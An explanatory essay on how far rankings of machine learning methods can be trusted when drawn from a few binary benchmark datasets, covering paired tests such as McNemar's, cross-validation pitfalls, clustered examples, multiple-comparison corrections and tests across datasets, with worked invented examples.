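# How far to trust rankings of learning methods drawn from a few binary benchmark datasets

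## What a ranking of learning methods claims

A learning method is a procedure that turns training data into a model, which here means a program that assigns labels to new items. Machine learning researchers rank these methods by running them on labelled datasets and comparing the results, usually by how often the models choose the right label.

The usual task is supervised classification, which *PMLB* (Olson, La Cava and colleagues, 2017) describes as finding a mapping from an item's features to one of K classes, using a training set of items whose classes the researcher already knows. A dataset is a collection of such items, or examples, with one labelling task. Researchers set some of the examples aside for scoring, and these are called test examples. A binary task has exactly two possible labels, and a multiclass task has three or more. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority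 vote* (2026), a paper on classifiers that vote, uses both kinds. Its binary tasks include predicting whether a mushroom is edible, whether a website is a phishing site, and whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its multiclass tasks include sorting protein structures into three classes and space-shuttle conditions into seven. Datasets also come from different domains, or kinds of data and setting, such as film reviews or hospital records.

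Methods and models are easy to confuse, because researchers can score a method only through the models it produces. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, separates them with two imaginary products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells needs one good model, which it trains and ships in the instrument. A company that sells an email program with a junk-mail filter has to choose a method, because the program will train a new model on the messages each user flags. A ranking of methods is the kind of claim the email company needs, since it concerns procedures that other people will run again on data the researchers never saw.

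### Why researchers share datasets

If two groups test their methods on different data, nobody can tell whether the higher score reflects a better method or easier data. Shared datasets remove that doubt. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a learning problem, a standard dataset with a fixed split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Even with all of these fixed, a gap in scores can still come from luck or from more careful tuning of one method.

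The practice of comparing methods on shared datasets goes back to the late 1950s, when Bill Highleyman, who worked on recognising handwritten characters, mailed his dataset to other researchers. It took hold in the late 1980s, after DARPA, the American defence research agency, tired of grand promises about artificial intelligence and began to fund concrete problems with public training data and scoring on held-out data. Public collections followed, and the best known, the UCI Machine Learning Repository, held more than 500 datasets by 2021 (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, *Fairness and Machine Learning*). Statistical testing came later and unevenly. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, reviewed the 1999 to 2003 papers of a leading conference and found that between a quarter and a half of those comparing classifiers used a statistical procedure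 to compare them. He found no established procedure for comparisons across several datasets.

### Why so many of the datasets are binary

Olson and colleagues gathered 165 public classification datasets. Roughly half are binary, and the rest have between 3 and 26 classes. A researcher who wants only a few datasets has good practical reasons to choose binary ones.

Scoring is simpler with two classes because a model can make only two kinds of mistake, a false alarm or a miss, and a single ROC curve shows the trade-off between them as the model's threshold changes. According to *A Multiclass ROC Curve* (2025), an analyst with more than two classes has to draw a curve for each class against all the others, or for each pair of classes, then decide how much weight to give each curve, and most weighting schemes have no coherent theory behind them.

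The chance level is also clear. When half the test examples carry each label, random guessing scores 50%. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper on training strong models with labels from weaker ones, balances its test sets for 22 language datasets this way, so chance is 50% on all of them. On balanced multiclass datasets, the chance level depends on the number of classes. Guessing scores 33% with three classes and under 4% with 26, so an accuracy of 60% is poor on a balanced binary task but would be impressive with 26 classes.

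Some methods were originally designed for only two classes. The standard example is the support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of points. To handle more classes, researchers train several binary machines, either one for each class against the rest or one for each pair of classes. *A Unified Optimization Framework for Multiclass Classification with Structured Hyperplane Arrangements* (2025) calls both approaches natural but suboptimal. Researchers who improve the two-class method can test it on two-class data without extending it to more classes.

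Habit also influences the choice of datasets. *Boosting Revisited* (2025), a comparison of methods that combine many simple classifiers into a strong one, still uses 13 binary datasets that Rätsch and colleagues proposed as a benchmark in 2001. Rätsch's team had made some of them by merging the classes of multiclass problems into two. Because many of the 13 are synthetic, the 2025 comparison adds seven real-world datasets.

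Language-model researchers also make binary datasets from question-answering sets. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) turn a question with k candidate answers into k items, each pairing the question with one candidate. The label is 1 if the candidate is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A question with four candidates, one of them correct, yields one item labelled 1 and three labelled 0, so a model that always answered 0 would be right 75% of the time. Lang and colleagues therefore keep equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers for each question, which lowers that figure to 50%. The conversion also changes the task, because a model that had to pick one answer from four now judges a single answer at a time. Although the conversion is easy, Lang and colleagues test on only three datasets, all of which are among the 22 in the OpenAI paper.

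### One table, three claims

In a hypothetical comparison, methods A and B each train one model on each of three binary datasets. On each dataset, the two models label the same 10,000 test examples, and A's model scores higher every time.

| Dataset (invented) | Test examples | A's lead, in percentage points | Extra examples A gets right, net |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 3.0 | 300 |
| Second | 10,000 | 0.8 | 80 |
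| Third | 10,000 | 1.6 | 160 |

A paper with these results would very likely state that A outperforms B. That could mean that A beat B on these test examples, that A beats B on data like these datasets, or that A is the better method in general. Evidence for one of these claims does not support the next, broader one.

**A beat B on these test examples.** A's models got 300, 80 and 160 more examples right than B's, which is indisputable unless the scoring code has a bug or some labels are wrong. The claim covers only the six trained models and their results on these 30,000 examples, so it is enough to decide a competition but not to choose a method for future use.

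**A beats B on data like these datasets.** This claim is a prediction about new examples from the same three sources. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the step from the table to this prediction a generalization inference and give three sufficient conditions for it: the test examples did not influence the models, they are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. If the first dataset holds film reviews from one website, the prediction covers next month's reviews on that website but not reviews from elsewhere.

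Since A and B are methods, the prediction has to hold for newly trained models too. Dietterich names four sources of random variation that can mislead a comparison: the choice of test examples, the choice of training examples, randomness inside the method (a neural network starts from random weights), and mislabelled test examples. He points out that only repeated runs can measure the effects of the training set and the method's own randomness. The invented table has one model per method per dataset, so it can't be used to measure either effect. A paired test, a significance test on the differences between two methods scored on the same items, accounts for random variation in the choice of test examples but not in training.

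**A is the better method in general.** This is a general claim, meaning that it covers datasets the study did not test. Dietterich framed the question of which method is better in general in terms of examples from new domains, and called it "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning." Supporting such a claim requires a varied collection of datasets, chosen without regard to which method wins on them. According to *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), it is widely recognised that claims of superiority require testing on many datasets. Olson and colleagues note that researchers still often use only a handful, and may pick ones that favour the new method.

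*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of tabular data that contains text, treats its 108 datasets as a sample from an unknown population of datasets. The comparison of A and B should be treated the same way, because a general claim about them concerns the population of datasets. Demšar states that the sample size in such a comparison is the number of datasets, however many examples each contains. For A and B that number is 3. The 30,000 test examples make the estimate of each lead more precise but don't increase the number of datasets.

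An example from Demšar's article shows how a test on three datasets can mislead. He compared two versions of C4.5, a method that learns decision trees, on 14 binary datasets from the UCI repository. One version had a setting tuned and the other had it left at zero. The tuned version scored higher on ten datasets, tied on two and lost on two. Its largest gain was 0.063, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and its largest loss was 0.008. Tuning helped on the collection as a whole, but a test on only breast cancer, iris and lung cancer would have shown the tuned version losing twice and tying once.

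A claim that a ranking holds "in general" also needs a stated scope, which papers rarely give. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish two ways of generalizing beyond the tested data. Extending a result to other benchmarks requires evidence that it survives changes in the data, the learning problem and the metric. Extending it to a whole task, such as classifying text, also requires an argument that the benchmark captures the task, that the metric reflects success at it, and that the data represent its classes, which three binary datasets can hardly do for a task with ten classes.

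Published rankings can fall short of what their wording suggests. *Position* (Oh, 2026) compared the leading models on ten public benchmarks in pairs. It checked whether each winner's lead was large relative to its variation across tasks, whether the winner won on more than 60% of tasks, and whether the order would hold with up to a fifth of the tasks removed. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one check. A passes the win-rate and removal checks trivially because it won on all three datasets. This reflects a limit of the checks as much as a strength of A, because they describe only the datasets already tested and have no bearing on the next one.

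Studies of image classification are good evidence that a general claim can be true and that one dataset can point to it. Freiesleben and Zezulka review studies of ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and report that scores fall sharply on new image datasets while the order of the models stays almost the same. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* goes further and treats rankings as the main thing benchmarks offer other researchers, though it adds that this stability has not carried over to the multi-task benchmarks now common for language models. The best ImageNet error fell from 28.2% to 3.57% between 2010 and 2015, so the methods in that record were often far apart. The image results are therefore probably weaker evidence about A and B, where the lead is only 0.8 points.

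### Measuring how far two rankings agree

A rank reversal occurs when two methods swap places because the dataset, task or protocol has changed. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) produced reversals without training any new models. They averaged the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark with eight tasks, over every possible choice of four tasks. Across the 70 choices, six different models ranked first.

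With more than two methods, one number can summarise how well two orders match. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of methods and checks whether the two rankings put that pair in the same order. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number of swapped pairs, divided by the number of all pairs:

tau = (pairs in the same order − swapped pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Suppose four methods finish in the order W, X, Y, Z on one dataset and X, W, Y, Z on another. Of the six pairs of methods, only W and X swap, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The share of swapped pairs is (1 − tau)/2, which here is one in six. A tau of 0 means half of all pairs have swapped, about what two unrelated rankings would produce.

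Tau counts every pair equally, so it can hide whether the winner changed, which is what a reader most wants to know. If the second dataset had ranked the methods W, X, Z, Y, tau would again be 0.67, but the winner would have stayed the same. With only two methods, such as A and B, there is one pair, so tau can only be 1 or −1.

*STRABLE* uses tau to estimate how closely the ranking from a limited number of datasets matches the one an unlimited number would give. Nobody can observe that ideal ranking, so the paper uses the agreement between the rankings from two separate finite benchmarks. On average, these should agree less with each other than either does with the ideal, so their agreement gives a cautious estimate of how far to trust a single benchmark.

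### What a p-value is

Papers often back a table like the one for A and B with a p-value. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than its observed value. The model usually includes a null hypothesis, an assumption that there is no difference.

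Suppose ten tosses of a coin give nine heads. If the coin is fair, the chance of a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, is 22 in 1,024, so the p-value is about 0.02. Many fields call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, and by that convention the tosses count as evidence against a fair coin.

The 0.02 comes from a calculation that assumes the coin is fair, so it is not the probability that the coin is fair. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) found the same mistake in machine learning papers that treated a 90% confidence level as the probability that one classifier beats another.

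A p-value also doesn't measure the size of a gap, because it depends on the amount of data as well. Benavoli and colleagues compared two classifiers on a small hepatitis dataset. With 15 accuracy differences from repeated training and testing, p was 0.077, which is not significant. With all 100 differences, p fell to 0.048, which is significant, even though the gap was trivial, at under one percentage point. They argue that no two classifiers have exactly the same accuracy, so a researcher with enough data can always reject the hypothesis that they do.

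For rankings of methods, the most important part of the definition is "under a specified statistical model," because the model determines what would vary if someone repeated the study. In a test over examples, a repeat would draw new test items from the same three datasets, so the sample for A and B is 30,000 items. In a test across datasets, a repeat would draw new datasets, so the sample is three datasets.

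## What a paired test on one dataset shows

When a paper calls method A's lead on one dataset significant, the researchers have usually run a paired test over the test examples. The standard choice for answers that are either right or wrong is McNemar's test (1947).

### Counting the disagreements

Each test example has one of four outcomes: both models are right, both are wrong, only A is right, or only B is right. The first two don't show which model is better, so they drop out of the comparison. If A alone is right on b examples and B alone is right on c, then A's lead in accuracy over n test examples is (b − c)/n.

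If the two models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items. A repair method is right and its baseline wrong on eight items, the reverse happens on one, and the two agree on the other eleven. The gap in accuracy is 7/20, or 35 percentage points, but the test uses only the nine disagreements. Nine tosses of a fair coin give a split of 8 to 1 or more uneven, in either direction, in 20 of 512 cases, so p is about 0.04.

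With more disagreements, a formula replaces the coin count:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The denominator is the standard deviation of b − c when the coin is fair, which is the typical size of a lead due to chance. So z is the lead in units of that standard deviation, and p is below 0.05 when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Papers report the test in slightly different forms. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the square of z, which must exceed 3.84 for significance, and also reports the ratio b/c as a measure of effect size. Dietterich subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring, because counts are whole numbers. This correction hardly matters with a thousand disagreements.

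In the invented comparison, A's and B's models disagree on 1,000 of the 10,000 test examples in each dataset.

| Dataset (invented) | Only A right (b) | Only B right (c) | A's lead, in points | 95% interval for the lead | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 650 | 350 | 3.0 | 2.4 to 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Second | 540 | 460 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Third | 580 | 420 | 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.2 | 5.1 |
| All 30,000 examples pooled | 1,770 | 1,230 | 1.8 | 1.4 to 2.2 | 9.9 |

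All four results are significant. The p-value is about 0.011 on the second dataset, below 10⁻⁶ on the third, and below 10⁻²² on the pooled examples.

Pairing matters on the second dataset. If both models are right about 85% of the time, treating their scores as if they came from separate sets of 10,000 examples gives a z of only 1.6, which is not significant. Some examples are hard for every model, and the unpaired calculation counts that shared difficulty as noise. Dietterich, who had used the unpaired test in his earlier work, concluded that nothing could justify using it again.

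The paired t-test is another common test. The analyst scores each example +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise, then divides the average score by its standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for language models that answer the same questions. On the second dataset it gives 2.53, the same as McNemar's z to two decimal places.

The paired bootstrap uses repeated sampling instead of a formula. The analyst draws 10,000 examples at random from the 10,000 in the test set, with repeats allowed, and keeps both models' answers attached to each one. The analyst then recomputes A's lead on the new set, repeats the whole process a thousand times or more, and takes the middle 95% of the leads as an interval. The bootstrap also works for scores that aren't simple averages over examples, such as F1, where counting disagreements isn't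 enough.

### What the p-value covers

All three tests treat the two trained models as fixed and the test examples as a random sample from the dataset's source. The p-value of 0.011 on the second dataset therefore means that if these two models were equally accurate on that source, about one sample in 90 would produce a split at least as lopsided as 540 to 460.

Pooling changes this less than the z of 9.9 suggests. The six models and the three sources stay the same, so the result is still no evidence about a fourth dataset. More than half of A's pooled lead comes from the first dataset.

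The test also leaves out the effects of tuning, the training sample and the random seed. Dietterich advised using McNemar's test only when the analyst believes that the effects of the training sample and the seed are small.

Ignoring variation from training did little harm in his experiments. He compared a decision-tree learner with a nearest-neighbour classifier, after adjusting them to be equally accurate on three datasets, and McNemar's test never gave false alarms more often than its 5% target. But his test sets had only about a hundred examples. At A and B's rate of disagreement, the random choice of a hundred test examples would move the lead by about three points, which can hide a lot of variation from training.

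With 10,000 test examples, that source of noise shrinks to about 0.3 points, while variation from training stays as large as it was. Suppose retraining both methods typically moves A's lead by half a point. The combined standard deviation is then about 0.6 points, and the 0.8-point lead on the second dataset is only 1.4 standard deviations from zero. A larger test set wouldn't reduce the variation from training. The 3.0-point lead would still be five standard deviations from zero, so ignoring variation from training matters most for small leads.

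Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, report a significant result that reversed when they included more versions of the method. They retrained a news summarisation method that a public leaderboard had listed as the best, along with its baseline. The best version of the new method scored 44.72 and the best version of the baseline scored 44.15 on a measure of word overlap with reference summaries (p < 0.0001). They then included all 30 versions of the new method, made by combining three strengths of one training setting, two types of noise and five seeds. Its average fell to 41.06 and the baseline scored higher, again with p < 0.0001.

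The seeds accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the new method's scores, and the training setting accounted for 15%. A careful user would avoid the bad values of that setting, so the second comparison partly measures how easy the method is to tune. Each p-value is correct for its own comparison, but a reader who saw only the first would not learn how much the win depended on one setting.

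### Why the size of the lead has to be reported

McNemar's z can be rewritten to show how it depends on the amount of data. If g is A's lead as a fraction of the test set and r is the share of examples on which the models disagree, then

z = g × √(n / r)

If the lead and the rate of disagreement stay fixed, z grows with the square root of the number of test examples. When two methods disagree on 10% of examples and one leads by 0.8 points, z is 0.8 with 1,000 examples, 2.5 with 10,000 and 8.0 with 100,000, even though the methods are the same in each case.

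With 400,000 test examples, even a lead of a tenth of a point would be significant. The examples that only one method classified correctly would split 20,200 to 19,800 in A's favor, giving a z of 2.0. A developer would rarely switch methods for one extra correct answer in a thousand, but the paper could still truthfully say that A was significantly better.

Similar p-values can also come from very different results. Benavoli and colleagues compared two classifiers on two small datasets and got p-values near 0.001 on both. On one dataset, the difference between the classifiers in individual test runs ranged from 10 points in favour of one to 25 points in favour of the other. On the second dataset, it ranged from 0 to 7 points in favour of one classifier.

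An interval for the lead solves most of this. Benavoli and colleagues treat gaps of less than one percentage point as too small to matter, which is a reasonable default, though the right threshold depends on the use. By that standard, A's lead on the first dataset is large enough to matter, since its interval starts at 2.4 points. On the second, the interval runs from 0.2 to 1.4 points, so the data show that A's model is ahead but not whether its lead is large enough to matter. When a result is not significant, a wide interval that includes zero means the study was too small to tell which method is better, not that the two are equal.

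### Cross-validation folds that share training data

The tests so far assume a test set not used in training. Researchers with little data often use cross-validation instead. They split the dataset into, say, ten parts, or folds, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. This produces ten differences between A and B, and running a paired t-test on them seems natural.

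The t-test assumes that the ten differences are independent, but with ten folds, any two training sets share 80% of the whole dataset. A quirk of the data that favours A in one fold is likely to favour it in others, so the differences vary less than they would across separate samples, and the test overstates the certainty of A's lead. Dietterich measured false alarms at up to twice the target rate. A variant that repeatedly draws random training and test sets did much worse, and he advised researchers never to use it.

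Ignoring the dependence between cross-validation folds is still a very common mistake. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, reviewed 210 studies from high-impact journals that had compared models with a test on cross-validation results, and 204 of them made this mistake.

Zeng and colleagues then ran a simulation. They made two copies of a dataset, independently scrambled the same share of labels in each, and trained the same method on both, so that neither model had a real advantage. With one run of ten-fold cross-validation, the usual tests found a significant difference about 19% of the time, against a target of 5%. With 30 repeats, they found one 77% of the time. Repeating cross-validation makes the estimate of the lead more stable, but the t-test treats the reused examples as new data. A large difference can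 remain significant under a stricter test, so Zeng and colleagues do not conclude that 97% of the studies have false findings.

Nadeau and Bengio proposed the usual repair, the corrected resampled t-test. The ordinary standard error of J differences with standard deviation s is s × √(1/J). The corrected version is

s × √(1/J + n_test/n_train)

where n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training examples in each split. As the researcher adds repeats, 1/J shrinks towards zero, but the second term stays the same. In ten-fold cross-validation the second term is 1/9, so no number of repeats can count for more than nine independent results.

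*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, gives an example with 50 differences that have an average of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary t-test gives t = 4.42 and p = 0.000055, while the corrected test gives t = 1.73 and p = 0.091. *HGPRGDel* (2026), a paper on choosing gene deletions, calculates that for a single run of five-fold cross-validation, the corrected standard error is exactly 1.5 times the ordinary one.

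The correction is an approximation because it assumes that the correlation between folds equals the share of data held out for testing. In Zeng and colleagues' main simulations with ten folds, it still gave too many false alarms in 44% of scenarios, though a different way of simulating the data removed the problem. Their alternative splits the dataset in half at random, runs cross-validation separately in each half, and repeats the process. The two halves share no examples, so the researcher can estimate the correlation instead of assuming it. But each method trains on only half the data, and this can change which method is better.

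Dietterich's alternative is five repeats of two-fold cross-validation with an adjusted t-test. Dietterich recommends it for methods fast enough to run ten times, and McNemar's test for those a researcher can run only once. Zeng and colleagues found that the t-test controls false alarms but misses many real differences.

Running McNemar's test on the pooled examples from all the folds doesn't avoid the problem. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* did this with five folds. After a reviewer objected, the paper acknowledged that pooling broke the test's independence assumption and presented the result only as a descriptive summary. When Zeng and colleagues used individual examples instead of fold averages in a test on one dataset, the false alarm rate rose from 24% to 38%. The comparison of A and B avoids this problem because its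 test examples are separate from its training data.

### Examples that come in clusters

Test examples can depend on each other even without cross-validation. Questions about the same passage, or recordings of the same patient, share features that make them easy or hard together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated examples.

As an extreme case, suppose the second dataset's 10,000 test examples were really 2,500 examples, each copied four times. The distinct examples would split 135 to 115, which gives a z of 1.3. Copying them turns the split into 540 to 460 and doubles z to 2.5 without adding any new data.

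Real clusters are less extreme but still matter. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) ran simulations with 250 groups of questions. The correct standard error was 1.4 to 2.1 times the one that ignored the groups, depending on the groups' size and how closely related their questions were. He notes that Miller found ratios of up to 3 on real language-model benchmarks. At a ratio of 1.4, A's z on the second dataset would fall from 2.5 to 1.8 and no longer be significant. The simulated ratios are for a single model's score, though, and the effect on a paired lead is probably often smaller, because difficulty that both models share cancels out.

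The remedy is to sample whole clusters instead of single records. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease prediction, compares two evaluation procedures with a paired bootstrap that draws whole patients. An analyst can do the same with film reviews by drawing whole films or reviewers, if the dataset identifies the film or reviewer for each review.

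### Many methods on one dataset

At a p-value threshold of 0.05, one in 20 tests of equally good methods gives a false alarm on average. Papers usually run several tests. Comparing every pair of four methods takes six tests, which would give at least one false alarm 26% of the time if they were independent. Tests on the same examples aren't independent, so Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one pair looked significantly different in 19% of the runs.

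The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. In the simulation it brought the rate down to about 4%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. If A and B were two of six methods compared on the second dataset, there would be 15 pairs to test and the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0033, so the p-value of 0.011 for A against B would not pass.

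The correction has to include every comparison the researchers ran, even those they left out of the paper. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for such tests, applied Holm's method to a 2024 table of nine language models scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. Nine models make 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, those of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant. Chandrahas had only each model's total score, so he could not use a paired test, which might have separated some of these neighbours.

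Mandujano Reyes scored six open models, each with about seven billion parameters, on the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, covering 14 subjects. Accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Because he had each model's answers to individual questions, he could pair the results by question. He first tested whether all six models could be equally good, and the paired test gave strong evidence that they were not (p about 0.0005). The same test without pairing gave weaker evidence (p = 0.013).

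A ranking of six models makes a claim about each of the 15 pairs. Five pairs differed significantly without correction, and three did after Bonferroni or Holm correction. No model led the next one down by more than 1.6 points, and the paired standard error of a gap was about 1.3 points, so no two adjacent models differed significantly even before correction. The order from first to sixth was mostly a guess, although the top model was clearly better than the bottom one.

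The result for one of the three surviving pairs also depended on the method. Mandujano Reyes reanalysed the scores with a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the differences between models while allowing for variation between subjects and between questions. His first version allowed only for variation between subjects and lost most of the benefit of pairing. The full version confirmed the difference for two of the three pairs. The third, Mistral-7B-v0.1 against Yi-6B, narrowly missed the threshold of 0.0033 with a p-value of 0.0034.

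## Testing across datasets instead of across examples

A general claim about A and B rests on three observations, the leads of 3.0, 0.8 and 1.6 points. Treating the 30,000 test examples as the sample for that claim is a statistical error. Psychologists who study language described this error decades before machine learning researchers began making it.

### Treating the chosen datasets as all datasets

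The psycholinguist Clark explained the error in 1973 with a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell it in *Can We Count on LLMs?*. Suppose that people spell English nouns and verbs equally well across the whole language. One experimenter, who believes nouns are easier, tests people on randomly drawn nouns and verbs and finds a significant advantage for nouns. A second experimenter draws different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs.

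Both experimenters did their arithmetic correctly. A random handful of nouns will nearly always differ slightly in difficulty from a random handful of verbs, and with enough participants that difference becomes statistically significant. Each experimenter has good evidence about the words on one list but almost none about nouns and verbs in general.

Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Statisticians call an effect fixed if it is constant across the population of interest, and random if it varies from one draw to the next. The experimenters treated their words as though any others would have given the same result. In a comparison of learning methods, the datasets correspond to the words and the test examples to the participants.

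In Forster and Dickinson's simulations of language experiments (*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*), tests that allowed for only one of the two sources of variation could, in extreme cases, give false alarms at ten or more times the intended rate.

Ball and colleagues show the same problem in evaluations of language models. They asked GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in a random list of mangoes and peaches, with 500 trials per condition. On lists of 20 items it was right 48.2% of the time, with a usual margin of error of about 4 points, which accounts only for the random choice of lists. When they moved the list to the front of the question, accuracy rose to 76.2%. When they kept the original wording but replaced the fruit with "airedale" and "aspidistra", it fell to 29.6%. A researcher who tried only one version could have reported a narrow interval for GPT-4's ability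 to count to 20 that excluded the results of both other versions.

### Counting dependent runs as independent

A related error is pseudoreplication, which means counting dependent measurements as independent. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) works through a case from its own experiments.

The experiments compared two sizes of a penalty used to decide which version of a model to keep during training. The outcome was macro-F1, the equally weighted average of each class's F1 score (a balance of precision and recall). Ahmadian used two image datasets under four conditions each, such as reduced training data or deliberately wrong labels, and a third dataset under one condition, for nine combinations in total. Each combination had five training runs, and Ahmadian chose a model from each run in two ways, which produced 90 paired differences.

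A test that treated all 90 pairs as independent gave p = 0.034 after Holm's correction for both scoring rules. But the pairs are not independent, because the two ways of choosing a model use the same training run, and the five runs share a dataset and a condition. Ahmadian therefore averaged the differences within each combination of dataset and condition and tested the eight combinations that belonged to the original design. The p-values rose to 0.50 for one scoring rule and 0.125 for the other. The average difference was about 0.003 in both analyses, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

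Even eight is too high a sample size for a claim about image classification in general. Ahmadian points out that the eight combinations come from only two datasets, so anything peculiar to one dataset affects four of them. The sample size for such a claim is two. Likewise, if a paper trains ten seeds of each method on three datasets and reports a test on 30 differences, its sample size for a general claim is three.

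### How precisely a few datasets measure the average gap

A short calculation shows the effect of adding datasets or examples. Let μ be A's average lead over the population of datasets. A's true lead varies between datasets with standard deviation s_b. The lead measured on one dataset also contains noise from the choice of test examples. The difference between the two models on a single example is +1, 0 or −1. If this difference has standard deviation s_e, the noise with n test examples has variance s_e²/n.

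The measured lead on one dataset therefore has variance s_b² + s_e²/n. Averaging over K independent datasets divides this by K:

variance of the average lead = s_b²/K + s_e²/(K n)

More test examples shrink only the part that contains s_e. Only more datasets shrink s_b²/K.

For A and B, the mean lead is 1.8 points and the three leads have a standard deviation of 1.11 points. Dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 0.64 points. Since the models disagree on 10% of examples, s_e is about 32 points, and with 10,000 examples per dataset, the standard error from the choice of examples is 0.32 points. About 0.10 of the measured variance of 1.24 therefore comes from the choice of examples and 1.14 from real differences between datasets, so s_b is about 1.07 points. This estimate of s_b includes variation from training, because the table has only one model per method per dataset.

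| Design, with the same variation as in the A and B example | Total test examples | Standard error of the mean lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 datasets, 10,000 examples each | 30,000 | 0.64 |
| 3 datasets, unlimited examples | unlimited | 0.62 |
| 6 datasets, 10,000 examples each | 60,000 | 0.45 |
| 30 datasets, 1,000 examples each | 30,000 | 0.27 |

Labelling unlimited test examples would improve the estimate by about 4%, while spreading the same 30,000 examples over 30 datasets would cut the standard error by more than half.

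The pooled McNemar test gave z = 9.9 because it left out s_b and used a standard error of 0.18 points instead of 0.64. If A and B were equally good on average across the population of datasets, but their gap still varied between datasets as much as it does here, the pooled test would report a significant winner about 58% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 100,000 examples per dataset, the rate would rise to about 85%. Adding datasets while still pooling the examples wouldn't lower the rate, because the test's standard error and the true one would shrink by the same factor.

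The 95% interval for the mean lead describes the results for A and B better than the pooled p-value does. It runs from about −1.0 to 4.6 points. It is wide partly because three observations give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, so the multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96.

The other is a prediction interval, which estimates A's lead on one new dataset. It has to allow for variation between datasets as well as uncertainty about the mean, so its half-width is the standard deviation multiplied by 4.30 × √(1 + 1/3). It runs from about −3.7 to +7.3 points. This interval is more useful to a reader choosing a method for a new task, and it includes sizeable losses for A.

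### Tests on the gaps themselves

The simplest test across datasets is a paired t-test on the three leads. Dividing the mean lead of 1.8 by its standard error of 0.64 gives t = 2.80, and with three observations p is about 0.11. With the same mean and standard deviation over six datasets, p would be about 0.01.

Demšar warns against this test for three reasons. First, leads on different datasets may not be comparable. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy removes half of the errors, while going from 60% to 61% removes one in forty, but the t-test counts both as one point. Second, with fewer than about 30 datasets, the test assumes that the leads are normally distributed, and a sample that small is not enough to check this. Third, outliers distort the test. If A's lead on the first dataset were 9 points instead of 3, the evidence for A would seem stronger, but the larger standard deviation would raise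 p from 0.11 to 0.28.

The sign test avoids all three problems by counting how many datasets each method wins. If neither method has an advantage, each dataset is like the toss of a fair coin. A wins all three datasets, which would happen by chance with probability 1/8, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. With K datasets, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^K.

| Datasets, all won by the same method | Two-sided p-value |
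|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |

A two-sided sign test on three datasets can never be significant at the 5% level, however large method A's leads over method B are. A would need to win on six datasets out of six, or on eight out of nine if it lost once. Demšar's table of critical values lists five wins out of five as significant at 5%, but that comes from a normal approximation, and the exact p-value is 0.0625.

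The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the relative sizes of the leads. The analyst ranks the leads from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the datasets that A won and, separately, the ranks of those it lost. The result is significant if the smaller sum is far below what chance would produce. When Demšar compared a tuned decision-tree learner with an untuned one on 14 datasets, the sums were 93 for the tuned learner and 12 for the untuned one. The smaller sum had to be 21 or less for significance, so the tuned learner was significantly better.

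A sign test on the same 14 datasets gives a less clear result. Demšar splits the two ties evenly between the methods, which gives the tuned version 11 wins out of 14. His table marks this as significant, but the exact p-value is 0.057. Dropping the ties instead gives ten wins to two and a p-value of 0.039. The Wilcoxon test is usually the better choice because it has more power on the same data, but it assumes symmetrically distributed differences.

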